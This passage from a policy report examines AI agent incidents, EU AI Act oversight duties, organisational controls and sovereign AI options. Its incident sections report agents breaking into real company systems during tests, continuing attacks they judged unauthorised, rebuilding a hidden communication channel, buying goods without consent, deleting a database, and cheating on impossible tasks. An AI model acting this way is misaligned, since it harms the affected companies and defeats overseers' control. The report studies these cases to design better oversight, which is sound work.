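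The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. According to CyberScoop, Opus 4.7 identified the systems as live and continued. Mythos 5 detected that it was on the open internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation because the system date was in 2026. A newer, unreleased model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Irregular also tested Google's Gemini, which broke into real systems three times and stopped each time it identified them as real.

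There is only weak evidence that later models are more careful. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both did harm substantially less often, though still at "concerning rates". They did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the replay is a poor guide to what they would do to a real company.

All these incidents are deviations by cost, because the known damage is well below $1.4 billion. Unless far larger losses emerge, they would still be deviations if the boundary were $100 million, the figure the 2011 assessment used for floods and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure.

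### Agents in ordinary use

Failures at organisations that merely use agents are harder to find. The Replit database deletion is the only one of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit that happened in deployment, and none of the 22 involves an agent that bound a company to a contract without authority.

Stix and colleagues describe another case from 2025, in which a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase. The agent bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to request consent before irreversible actions such as buying goods or sending emails.

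Both cases are deviations, since one purchase costs little and the database's owner soon regained control. In both, the permissions were too loose. Replit's agent had been told not to change anything and Operator had been trained to ask first, but the software allowed them to act anyway. The benefits agency could prevent a failure like Replit's by giving its agent read-only access to the claims database. It could prevent one like Operator's by requiring an official's confirmation in the payment system itself, where the agent cannot skip it.

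### Rogue agents or failed isolation

Pistillo and colleagues call the 2026 incidents at developers the first real-world series of bounded loss of control. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier scale by Stix and her three co-authors, who all also worked on the later report. The scale places everything below $1.4 billion outside loss of control, and Pistillo and colleagues do not test the incidents against that sum.

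They do describe bounded loss as covering events that "could" significantly affect American homeland security. If potential damage counts, the Hugging Face intrusion may qualify, because the agents held credentials they could have used for something worse. But many ordinary cyberattacks would then qualify too, and the cost boundary would hardly matter.

The intrusion's persistence is a better argument for the higher grade. The agents rebuilt their channel within days of losing it, and two companies had to work to get them out. The intrusion therefore resembles a deviation in its severity and a bounded loss in its persistence. The scale's single cost estimate does not show this difference.

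Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that the agents went "rogue", because they think it shifts responsibility away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. The models were told to find complex paths through a computer system, and they did. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines, even if it will never train a leading model.

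The missed warnings support them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the intrusion told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

However, Woodward and Rogoyski overstate the case when they attribute the result to a system with no representation of its operator's intent. OpenAI published reasoning in which an agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then continued the attack. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until a fellow agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risks, concluded that the agents knew the attack was out of scope.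 One investigator, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what drives its behaviour, but here it is evidence against a simple misunderstanding.

Bouke offers a way to separate the two explanations. The chance that an agent oversteps its limits in a given run is a × b, where a is the chance that it tries something forbidden and b is the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. In one experiment that Bouke cites, agents tried a prohibited action in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent, so the surroundings stopped half of the attempts. In another, agents tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Judged only by successes, the second group would seem much better behaved, although it tried slightly more often.

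By this reasoning, Woodward and Rogoyski are concerned with (b), and Pistillo and colleagues mostly with (a). In 19 of Bouke's 22 incidents, an environment that should have been isolated had an open route to the outside, so better isolation would probably have prevented much of the harm. Better isolation would not have changed what the agents tried to do, which matters to a deployer whose agent needs access to real systems.

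### Impossible tasks and the option to give up

Agents seem especially likely to overstep when they cannot succeed legitimately. The test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unapproved channel. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93/198) / (0.07/700).

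An agent that keeps trying gets more chances to overstep. Suppose the benefits agency's agent is looking for a doctor's letter that does not exist. On each attempt there is a 2 per cent chance that it tries to open another agency's records, and a 50 per cent chance that the software lets it, so the chance that it opens them on that attempt, a × b, is 1 per cent. The agent may also stop and tell an official that it cannot find the letter. Bouke's model gives the chance that the agent opens the records before it stops.

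| Chance of stopping safely, per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | With no limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 9% | 7% | 10% | 10% |

With only ten attempts, the option to stop makes little difference. With 100, it reduces the risk from 63 to 10 per cent if the agent uses it readily. The calculation assumes that the chances stay the same across attempts, but a search that keeps failing may become riskier as it goes on. OpenAI found that agents that put more effort into reasoning sometimes pursued increasingly risky strategies.

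Experiments give some support for letting models stop a task or refer it to a person. In a test with impossible programming tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54 per cent of cases, but in only 9 per cent when it could flag a task for human review. The mechanism for stopping also has to work. During a test in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfigured command prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times and still ended the run by acting outside its authorised limits.

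### Missing denominators and chosen disclosures

Anthropic published the number of test runs it had searched, which most incident reports omit. Of 141,006 runs, six were involved in the three incidents, or about one in 23,500 (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the six were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend from one in 64,000 to one in 11,000, but four of them affected the same organisation, so they may not be independent.

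Even this rate is hard to interpret, because a run in a properly isolated environment could not have reached a real company, whatever the agent tried. If only 1,000 of the runs had an open route to the internet, the rate among those would be 6 in 1,000. The July count also omitted the January incident with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

For the other incidents, readers usually don't know how many runs there were or how many attempts failed. Bouke found that nine of the 22 reports do not make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits, and five do not mention whether it stopped or carried on. When a second reader independently answered the first question, the two agreed in only 55 per cent of cases. They disagreed mostly because one of them inferred an answer the report had not stated.

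Developers also decide what outsiders may examine. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They could not establish how often similar things had happened during training. According to The Decoder, METR says that this would require searching the training data.

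Victims are not a reliable source of reports either. According to CyberScoop, two of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* says that none of the three had noticed. The public would know little about these cases if Anthropic had not searched its records and published its findings.

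The fact that 21 of Bouke's 22 incidents come from tests and training does not necessarily mean that agents in ordinary use are safer. Developers keep transcripts, and since July they have had a strong reason to search them. Deployers may not keep comparable records, or may see no benefit in publishing a failure. Bouke also included only incidents that a developer, evaluator or authority reported first-hand, which may be why Operator's purchase is missing.

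The benefits agency could learn more from its logs if it recorded blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose its agent tried to open another agency's records 400 times last month and the software blocked 398 of the attempts. An incident report would list two minor breaches, but the 400 attempts would justify suspending the agent until somebody found the cause.

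## Oversight rules and practices inside organisations

A log of blocked attempts protects claimants only if somebody at the benefits agency reads it and has the power to suspend the agent. The European Union's AI Act will require many deployers to do parts of this work. Guidance from Singapore's government and an Australian association of governance and risk professionals covers some of the practical detail.

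### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The Act's main oversight duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex III, which lists these uses, also covers systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The benefits agency's agent would therefore probably be high-risk if the agency were in the EU.

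The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. It requires the provider to make sure that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

| Required ability | Example at the benefits agency | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Knowing that the agent often misreads handwriting | The provider may change the model overnight |
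| Remain aware of automation bias | Being wary after a long run of good proposals | People often don't notice an agent's influence |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what a confidence score of 80 per cent means | The agent may be right less often than its score suggests |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Paying a claim that the agent proposed to refuse | The official has 84 seconds |
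| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halting new refusals while existing payments continue | New claims pile up |

The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not set a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that an overseer must catch. The agency could give its officials all five abilities for any single claim but too little time to use them on 300 claims a day.

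The rule is more specific for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person misses 10 per cent of false matches, both will miss only 1 per cent when they judge independently, but still 10 per cent when the second simply follows the first.

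Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. The original wording, which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for oversight, but deployers remain free to organise their own staff, so a court may have to decide how much time is enough.

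If the agency has reason to think that the agent endangers people's health, safety or rights even when officials follow the instructions, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the national regulator. Suspension would delay most claims, so managers would have a strong reason not to look for evidence of danger. That reason would be weaker if they had kept enough examiners to process claims without the agent.

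Keeping the logs for six months may not be long enough. A claimant who wins an appeal after eight months may find that the agency has deleted the record of what the agent read. Article 26 requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, so the agency should keep them at least until the deadline for appeals has passed, unless data-protection law prevents this.

Deployers do not have to comply with these duties yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for the stand-alone systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, Article 26 applies from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

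Deployers could use the postponement to check whether their oversight works. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published before the postponement by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a consultant says that knowing the wording of Article 26 will not be enough and advises deployers to collect evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems.

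### Guidance for organisations and their directors

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) accepts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its work. Users may add their own limits, for example on the size of a purchase.

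IMDA prefers limits enforced by software, because an agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. It also suggests that the system block an action by default if no approver can be reached or no rule covers the action. At the benefits agency, that default would suit a proposal to stop somebody's payments, but it would do harm if it blocked a routine monthly payment, where the safer default is to keep paying.

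IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The newer version recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides and short response times can indicate rubber-stamping. Good proposals can also produce these figures, so the agency would learn more by comparing the time officials spend on sound proposals with the time they spend on ones that later turn out to be wrong. If the times are the same, the officials are probably not noticing anything suspicious in the wrong ones.

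In IMDA's example of how to divide responsibilities, board members and senior executives decide which uses of agents to permit, which data the agents may access and how staff escalate problems. The Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI*, a guide for directors and governance staff, recommends a general working knowledge of how agents operate and discusses how directors can show that an agent's decisions were "reasonable, lawful, and aligned with organisational intent".

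To demonstrate that, a director needs records of the decisions as well as a policy. A board cannot read 2,400 claims a day, but it can ask who can suspend the agent, when staff last tried to, and how many wrongful refusals were in the latest sample. Both guides are expert opinion, and a court could hold a director to a higher or lower standard than they describe. Diligent, one of the Australian guide's sponsors, sells governance software.

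### Eight parts of a working arrangement

The rules and guidance, together with the evidence from experiments and incidents, suggest an arrangement with eight parts.

| Part | Example at the benefits agency | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One senior official is responsible for the agent and can suspend it | Expert opinion |
| Written mandate | The agent may pay up to $500 per claim and $60,000 a day in total | Incidents and experiments, for limits that software enforces |
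| Approval of listed actions | An official approves every refusal | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Sampling of the rest | An official checks a random 5 per cent of automatic payments | Statistical reasoning |
| Logs | Staff can reconstruct what the agent read and did | Incidents that developers found by searching their records |
| Tested stop | Staff halt the agent without warning every three months | Incidents in which stopping was slow or failed |
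| Manual capacity | Examiners can process urgent claims without the agent | Expert opinion and cases of withdrawn access |
| Non-delegable decisions | Only a person may end an existing benefit | Expert opinion |

PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, uses agents to draft reports. Its case study for IMDA describes an owner who remains accountable for the application, while other teams assess the risks, build the software and review the drafts. An owner also needs the power to act, and Frimpong recommends giving oversight staff direct access to technical information and concentrating veto power instead of spreading it across departments. OpenAI's failure to pass on the early warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion is consistent with that advice, but one incident cannot show that a named owner would have passed them on.

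IMDA illustrates the mandate with a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. Replit's agent deleted a database, which is a reason to prefer limits of this kind to written instructions.

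Terminal 3 sets the maximum transfer at the total of base salaries plus a margin. With salaries of $1 million and a 5 per cent margin, the agent could pay out no more than $1.05 million. The ceiling alone would not stop it from paying the right total to the wrong people, so the other limits matter too. Terminal 3 gives no figures on how often the hardware has blocked an action.

Logs are more useful if each agent has its own identity, tied to a person or department, so that investigators can see which agent acted and for whom. Logs should record the agent's actions as well as its explanations because, as IMDA notes, a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions only by searching old records, which is a good reason to keep logs.

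Organisations need to rehearse stopping an agent because switching off the model may leave work half done. A drill at a benefits agency, for example, would measure how long staff take to halt the agent, whether they can still cancel the payment orders it has sent, and whether monthly payments continue. IMDA's advice on the agent platform OpenClaw also includes attempting forbidden actions before launch to confirm that the restrictions work.

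IMDA's May version adds a warning that losing professional skills can threaten an organisation's ability to keep operating. The agency's eight officials could each examine one claim a day from scratch before seeing the agent's proposal. This would take each official about 17 minutes a day and give the agency 160 independent judgements a month to compare with the agent's. It would preserve the officials' skills but hardly reduce the backlog if the agent stopped, so the agency would also need trained people it could call back from other jobs.

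### How many decisions people can check

An organisation can calculate in advance how much time its reviewers need. If a national licensing office makes 2,000 decisions a day with an agent's help, and a proper check takes five minutes, checking every decision would take about 167 hours, or an eight-hour day for 21 reviewers. At the benefits agency, five-minute checks of all 2,400 claims would take 29 officials seven hours each, but the agency has eight officials.

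If the licensing office checks a random 5 per cent of decisions instead, the checks take only about eight hours a day. If 1 per cent of all decisions, or 20 a day, are faulty, the sample contains one of them on average, and the other 19 take effect unchecked.

A random sample is therefore better for measuring the agent's error rate than for catching individual errors. If the reviewer finds 20 faulty decisions among the 2,000 checked over 20 working days, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent.

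The sample may also be slow to reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose the office investigates whenever it finds at least ten faults in a week's sample of 500. At the usual error rate, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 3 per cent of weeks. If the rate doubled, the office would still miss the change in almost half of weeks.

Ranking decisions by stakes and reversibility makes better use of the same eight hours. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 decisions withdraw a licence that someone needs to earn a living, and a fault in one of these does 50 times as much harm as a fault elsewhere. If these 100 are faulty as often as the others, they account for one of the day's 20 faults but 72 per cent of the expected harm.

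| Decisions checked | Reviewing time per day | Faulty decisions reached, out of 20 | Share of expected harm reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 167 hours | 20 | 100% |
| Random 5% | 8 hours | 1 | 5% |
| The 100 licence withdrawals | 8 hours | 1 | 72% |
| The 100 withdrawals and a random 5% of the rest | 16 hours | About 2 | 74% |

The random sample in the last row adds little direct protection, but without it the office would not know how often the agent makes mistakes in the other 1,900 decisions. The table's figures hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognised only one in five, checking the licence withdrawals would prevent about 14 per cent of the harm.

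Ranking decisions by risk saves less time when more of them are consequential. Dayos, an AI automation company whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, scored each type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed and how feasible human review was. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

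With the same proportions, the licensing office would need 50 hours a day to approve 600 decisions. Its staff would need another 50 hours to spend 15 minutes on each of the 200 decisions that the agent is not allowed to handle, and five more to check a 5 per cent sample of the rest. The total of 105 hours would require 14 people instead of 21. Dayos reports how much it saved in software fees but not how many mistakes its agent made, so its experience does not show that these proportions are safe.

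The ranking can be wrong. At Dayos, people set the rules for each type of request, but the agent reads and routes the requests, so one it misreads could go through without an engineer's approval. The licensing office could reduce this risk by basing the ranking on facts the agent cannot change, such as the legal type of the decision, and by continuing to sample low-ranked decisions.

A reversible mistake also does lasting harm if nobody notices it. Dayos's employees know at once whether a password reset has worked, but a claimant who is paid slightly too little every month may never find out, even though an official could correct the payment in a minute.

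### Decisions reserved for people

An organisation can go further than requiring approval and list decisions that may not be delegated to an agent. Companies leave decisions to people in different ways. Dayos bars its agent from security changes. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on the sources of a client's wealth, and people must check and approve each memo. X0PA, a recruitment software company, leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters, who see the agent's scores and the reasons for its ranking.

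A recruiter who makes the final selection may still be choosing from the top of a list that the agent ranked. Analysts in the coin-flip experiment still made the final recommendation, but the agent influenced the methods that led to it. To give people real control over a decision, an organisation would also have to leave them the choices that largely determine the outcome, such as how the agent scores applicants or when it treats a doctor's letter as missing evidence.

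The benefits agency's list might include ending an existing benefit, changing the criteria for review and widening the agent's permissions. It should also include changes to the list itself, because a manager with a growing backlog will be tempted to shorten it. Dayos says it may let its agent perform some of the excluded actions as safeguards improve. That is reasonable if a senior person makes the decision and records the test results that support it.

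A long list of decisions reserved for officials can be as hard to maintain as requiring them to approve every decision. If the agency reserved every refusal for its officials, examining those claims by hand would take almost all of their time and leave little for approving large payments or checking a sample of small ones.

Organisations may also reserve a decision for a person for reasons other than accuracy. A government, for example, may want a person to take responsibility for ending someone's income even if the agent makes fewer mistakes. An experiment could measure the resulting errors and delays, but whether to accept them is a political and moral question.

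### Control on paper

An agency could adopt all eight parts and still have little control. For example, the owner may need consent from three departments to suspend the agent, and reviewers may sign reserved decisions without reading them. Frimpong's more general "governance inversion" hypothesis is that regulation can add formal structures while weakening control. Frimpong argues that organisations can often show that they followed procedures more easily than they can show that they are able to intervene. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly warns that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

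Documentation can also take time away from review. IMDA suggests that organisations may ask for a written justification when someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. If the benefits agency required a 20-second note on every proposal, officials would have 64 seconds instead of 84 to consider each proposal. The 2,400 notes a day would also be hard for anyone to read. The agency would do better to require notes only for its most serious decisions.

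Performance targets can cause similar problems. If managers expect officials to override 5 per cent of proposals, officials may reject sound ones to reach the target. A seeded-flaw test, in which some proposals contain deliberate errors, is harder to pass by rejecting sound proposals if it includes them and counts wrongful rejections.

Still, rules can give overseers power they would otherwise lack. Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, an official who is responsible for an agent but has no authority to intervene can tell her managers that they are breaking the law. Frimpong does not argue against regulation. The Article 26 duties do not apply yet, so nobody can observe whether they increase control or mostly produce documents.

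Inspectors could reduce the risk that an organisation follows its oversight rules only on paper by asking staff to demonstrate them. They could pick a claim the AI agent refused three months ago and have staff reconstruct the decision from the logs, give an examiner a new claim to process by hand, and order staff to stop the agent without warning. At a benefits agency, for example, stopping the agent for an hour might delay about 300 claims. The agency might therefore prefer to hold the drill on a quiet day, but it would then learn less about how quickly staff could stop the agent on a busy day.

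## Arrangements for keeping control when the supplier is foreign

After a withdrawal like the one in June 2026, the benefits agency would need something else to run, because its officials could not switch the agent back on as they can after a stop drill. A state that depends on a foreign supplier can negotiate for continued access, run a substitute on machines it controls, share such machines with its neighbours, or train its own model.

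Woodward and Rogoyski estimate what a state without a leading AI developer would pay for the kinds of control it could achieve. Their figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The last column of the table adds what the state would still need from others.

| What the state pays for | Rough cost | Risk it reduces | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to a foreign model | Imported chips and models trained elsewhere |
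| Legal control over data, with power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data | The systems themselves may be foreign |
| An open-weight model adapted to a national language or field | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Neglect of local needs by the market | The original developer's new versions |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use the available models | Access to the models under test |

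### Promises of continued access

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate over AI models as they do over energy and defence supplies. Under an agreement, the supplier's government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its partners before imposing a restriction, make exceptions for allies and offer remedies if it broke the terms.

Such an agreement costs little money but may require concessions. The United Arab Emirates obtained advanced American computing power by accepting US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Some states can offer something else. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the leading maker of the lithography machines that advanced chip factories need.

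An agreement between governments can bind the authority that issues export bans, which a contract with a provider cannot do. But its value depends on later governments keeping it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued export rules that gave 18 close allies preferential access and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rules in May, before their main obligations took effect. An agency that had planned around its country's status under the rules would have had to redo its plans after four months.

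Governments can also limit guaranteed access to certain users. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers keep serving allied cybersecurity agencies and operators of essential services even when they restrict general access. That arrangement might not cover a benefits agency.

### Running a model at home

Sovereign inference means using a trained model to produce answers on domestically controlled machines, whoever trained it. A copy of an open-weight model already on those machines keeps working if the developer's government bans new exports. A licensed closed model offers weaker protection, because the state could lose the right to use it even if it is stored on the state's own machines.

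The equipment for one agency is affordable. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for running its open-weight model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A small installation may cost more per chip, and it would also need staff and electricity.

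Suppose a national centre serves 30 agencies, each of which needs 64 chips when it loses its foreign model. An export ban would affect all 30 on the same day, so the centre needs 1,920 chips, costing roughly $58 million to $96 million. A finance ministry might prefer to buy 192 chips, enough for three agencies, because equipment failures rarely affect more than three at once. After a ban, 192 chips would meet only a tenth of the demand. The ministry must either pay for the full capacity or decide in advance which agencies come first.

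Britain has taken this route. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, its public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold within a year, mainly through Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The machine draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a leading model draws roughly 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can therefore run and test capable models, but it still needs American companies for the best ones.

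### Products sold as sovereign AI

Governments can also buy commercial products marketed as providing AI sovereignty. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveyed those sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and a selection of smaller companies. It found that these products can give a country more control over its data and machines, but often shift its dependence instead of removing it.

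They distinguish three types of sovereign cloud.

| Type | Who operates it | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud with extra controls | The American company | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | US law still applies to the operator |
| Partner-operated cloud | A local company using American technology | S3NS in France, majority-owned by Thales and built on Google Cloud | The local operator relies on the American company's technology |
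| Disconnected cloud | Security-cleared local staff | Google Distributed Cloud | The technology is still American, and some systems may be less isolated than they seem |

With the first type, a customer can keep its encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud so that Microsoft cannot read the stored data, but this does not keep the service running. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues interpret this promise as an admission that such an order could apply to them. A court case could also take much longer than a benefits agency can wait.

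By June 2026 OpenAI had 18 national partnerships, which offer locally adapted versions of its models and, in some countries, domestic data centres. The partner countries cannot inspect or modify the underlying models. Nvidia had led or supported the construction of "AI factories", ready-made computing centres, in 25 countries. These countries own more of their equipment, but they might have to rewrite a lot of code to switch to another company's chips. Many smaller suppliers depend on the same companies. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, promises Australian models and data centres but uses Nvidia's chips.

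Meinhardt and colleagues relied on public announcements and did not test whether any service would survive a withdrawal. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to their institute, Stanford HAI, and one of the four researchers consults for Google. These ties make the criticism of the companies' products more credible, but they are also a reason for more caution about the advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers.

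A sovereign cloud does not necessarily protect access to the model that runs on it. In June, customers who used Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to the model's supplier.

### Four levels in a European proposal

On 3 June 2026, nine days before that withdrawal, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. It would require public bodies to assess the risks before buying cloud services and to choose a level of assurance that matches those risks. The table combines two law firms' accounts from Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* and *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*.

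| Level | Main requirements | Commission's estimate of need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data stay in the EU | About 70% of existing public-sector workloads |
| 2 | Operating staff are also in the EU, and foreign-controlled providers guarantee continuity and avoid exposure to foreign trade controls | – |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship criteria for staff, though the Commission may recognise some foreign providers | – |
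| 4 | Full control over the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | About 1% of public services |

Level 1 would not have helped in June, because a model can become unavailable even when every file stays in Europe. Level 2 addresses the problem directly, but it is hard to see how an American company could guarantee that it would not obey an American export order. Even level 3 might leave a gap if a European-owned cloud served an American model, depending on whether regulators treated the model as part of the cloud service.

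The higher levels are for activities that help preserve public order, typically in sectors such as energy, health and banking. The benefits agency would have to assess whether disability payments qualify. If it chose level 1, it would meet its legal duty but remain as exposed to a withdrawal as before.

The proposal is not yet law. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) describes a draft report that Parliament's two lead members presented on 11 November. They want common standards and accredited auditors because they fear that companies would otherwise seek whichever label is easiest to get. Parliament still has to settle its final position and negotiate with the Council, which represents the member states. The target for adoption is late 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), several EU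 stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. The reserve model costs less than training one, and no provider can switch it off. How much an organisation loses by falling back on it depends on the task.

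The gap is large for cyberattacks. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models. The tests included exploiting 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and carrying out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
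| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the first test, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. The gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models may be smaller in practice, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards and ordinary customers would meet more refusals. The network attack was also attempted only ten times, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45 per cent.

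Woodward and Rogoyski give no single figure for the lag on general work. They think a fallback may now be capable rather than markedly inferior, but warn that the gap has fluctuated and could widen again. The benefits agency needs to know how far the substitute lags on the benefit claims it handles, and it can measure this. A national cybersecurity centre has more reason to worry, because its opponents may be using the best models.

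Governments may restrict open-weight models too. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked for safeguards on risky uses instead of limits on publication. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others made a similar case two days later, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for the opposite position. Companies on both sides would gain commercially from the policy they recommended. China's government could also stop its developers from publishing future models.

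Some people consider such restrictions futile because software is easy to copy. American controls on exporting strong encryption had largely collapsed by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls can do harm for months or years before they fail. They therefore recommend storing the weights and having enough computing power to run them, instead of relying on a download site or a hosted service. However, a stored copy does not improve, and a domestic law could still prevent a public body from using it.

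### Sharing capacity and training a model

Small states can share the cost of machines and specialists. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and build four or five large computing centres with about 100,000 chips each. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would add a EuroCloud Federation for sharing between EU institutions and national public bodies, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. India obtained a supercomputer in 2026 with money from the United Arab Emirates and chips from the United States.

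Sharing works well for testing models, employing scarce experts and hosting everyday work. It saves less on emergency capacity, because every member could need the machines at the same time if America banned exports. Members also come to depend on each other, so they should agree in advance how to divide the capacity. The chips would still be imported, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

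Most states cannot afford to train a frontier model, one as capable as the world's best, because the price keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates by Epoch AI that the cost of the final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. A state would also need researchers whom the leading companies already employ, and know-how those companies have built up over years.

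Matching an older model's performance gets cheaper over time, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose a leading model cost $50 million to train in 2023. Three years later, a state could train an equally good model for about $2 million, even without cheaper chips. But if the cost of leading models had grown 2.4-fold each year, the best model of 2026 would cost about $690 million, more than 300 times as much. To keep up with the leading models, the state would have to more than double its spending every year.

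Building models for a narrower purpose is more affordable. Singapore's government put roughly $52 million into SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Its developers do not intend it to compete with the leading models.

### Rules outside the model

A substitute is of little use if the agency's rules exist only inside the model it has lost. Wei and Shu propose an arrangement for armed forces that keeps the rules, the records and the final authority in software the state owns. Their design works in steps:

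1. The system records where each piece of information came from.
2. One or more models analyse it and return their results in a common format.
3. State-owned software chooses which model handles a task, applies the state's limits and sends doubtful cases to a more senior person.
4. An authorised person decides whether to act, since no model can trigger an action itself.
5. The system logs the model's version, the rules applied and what people changed.

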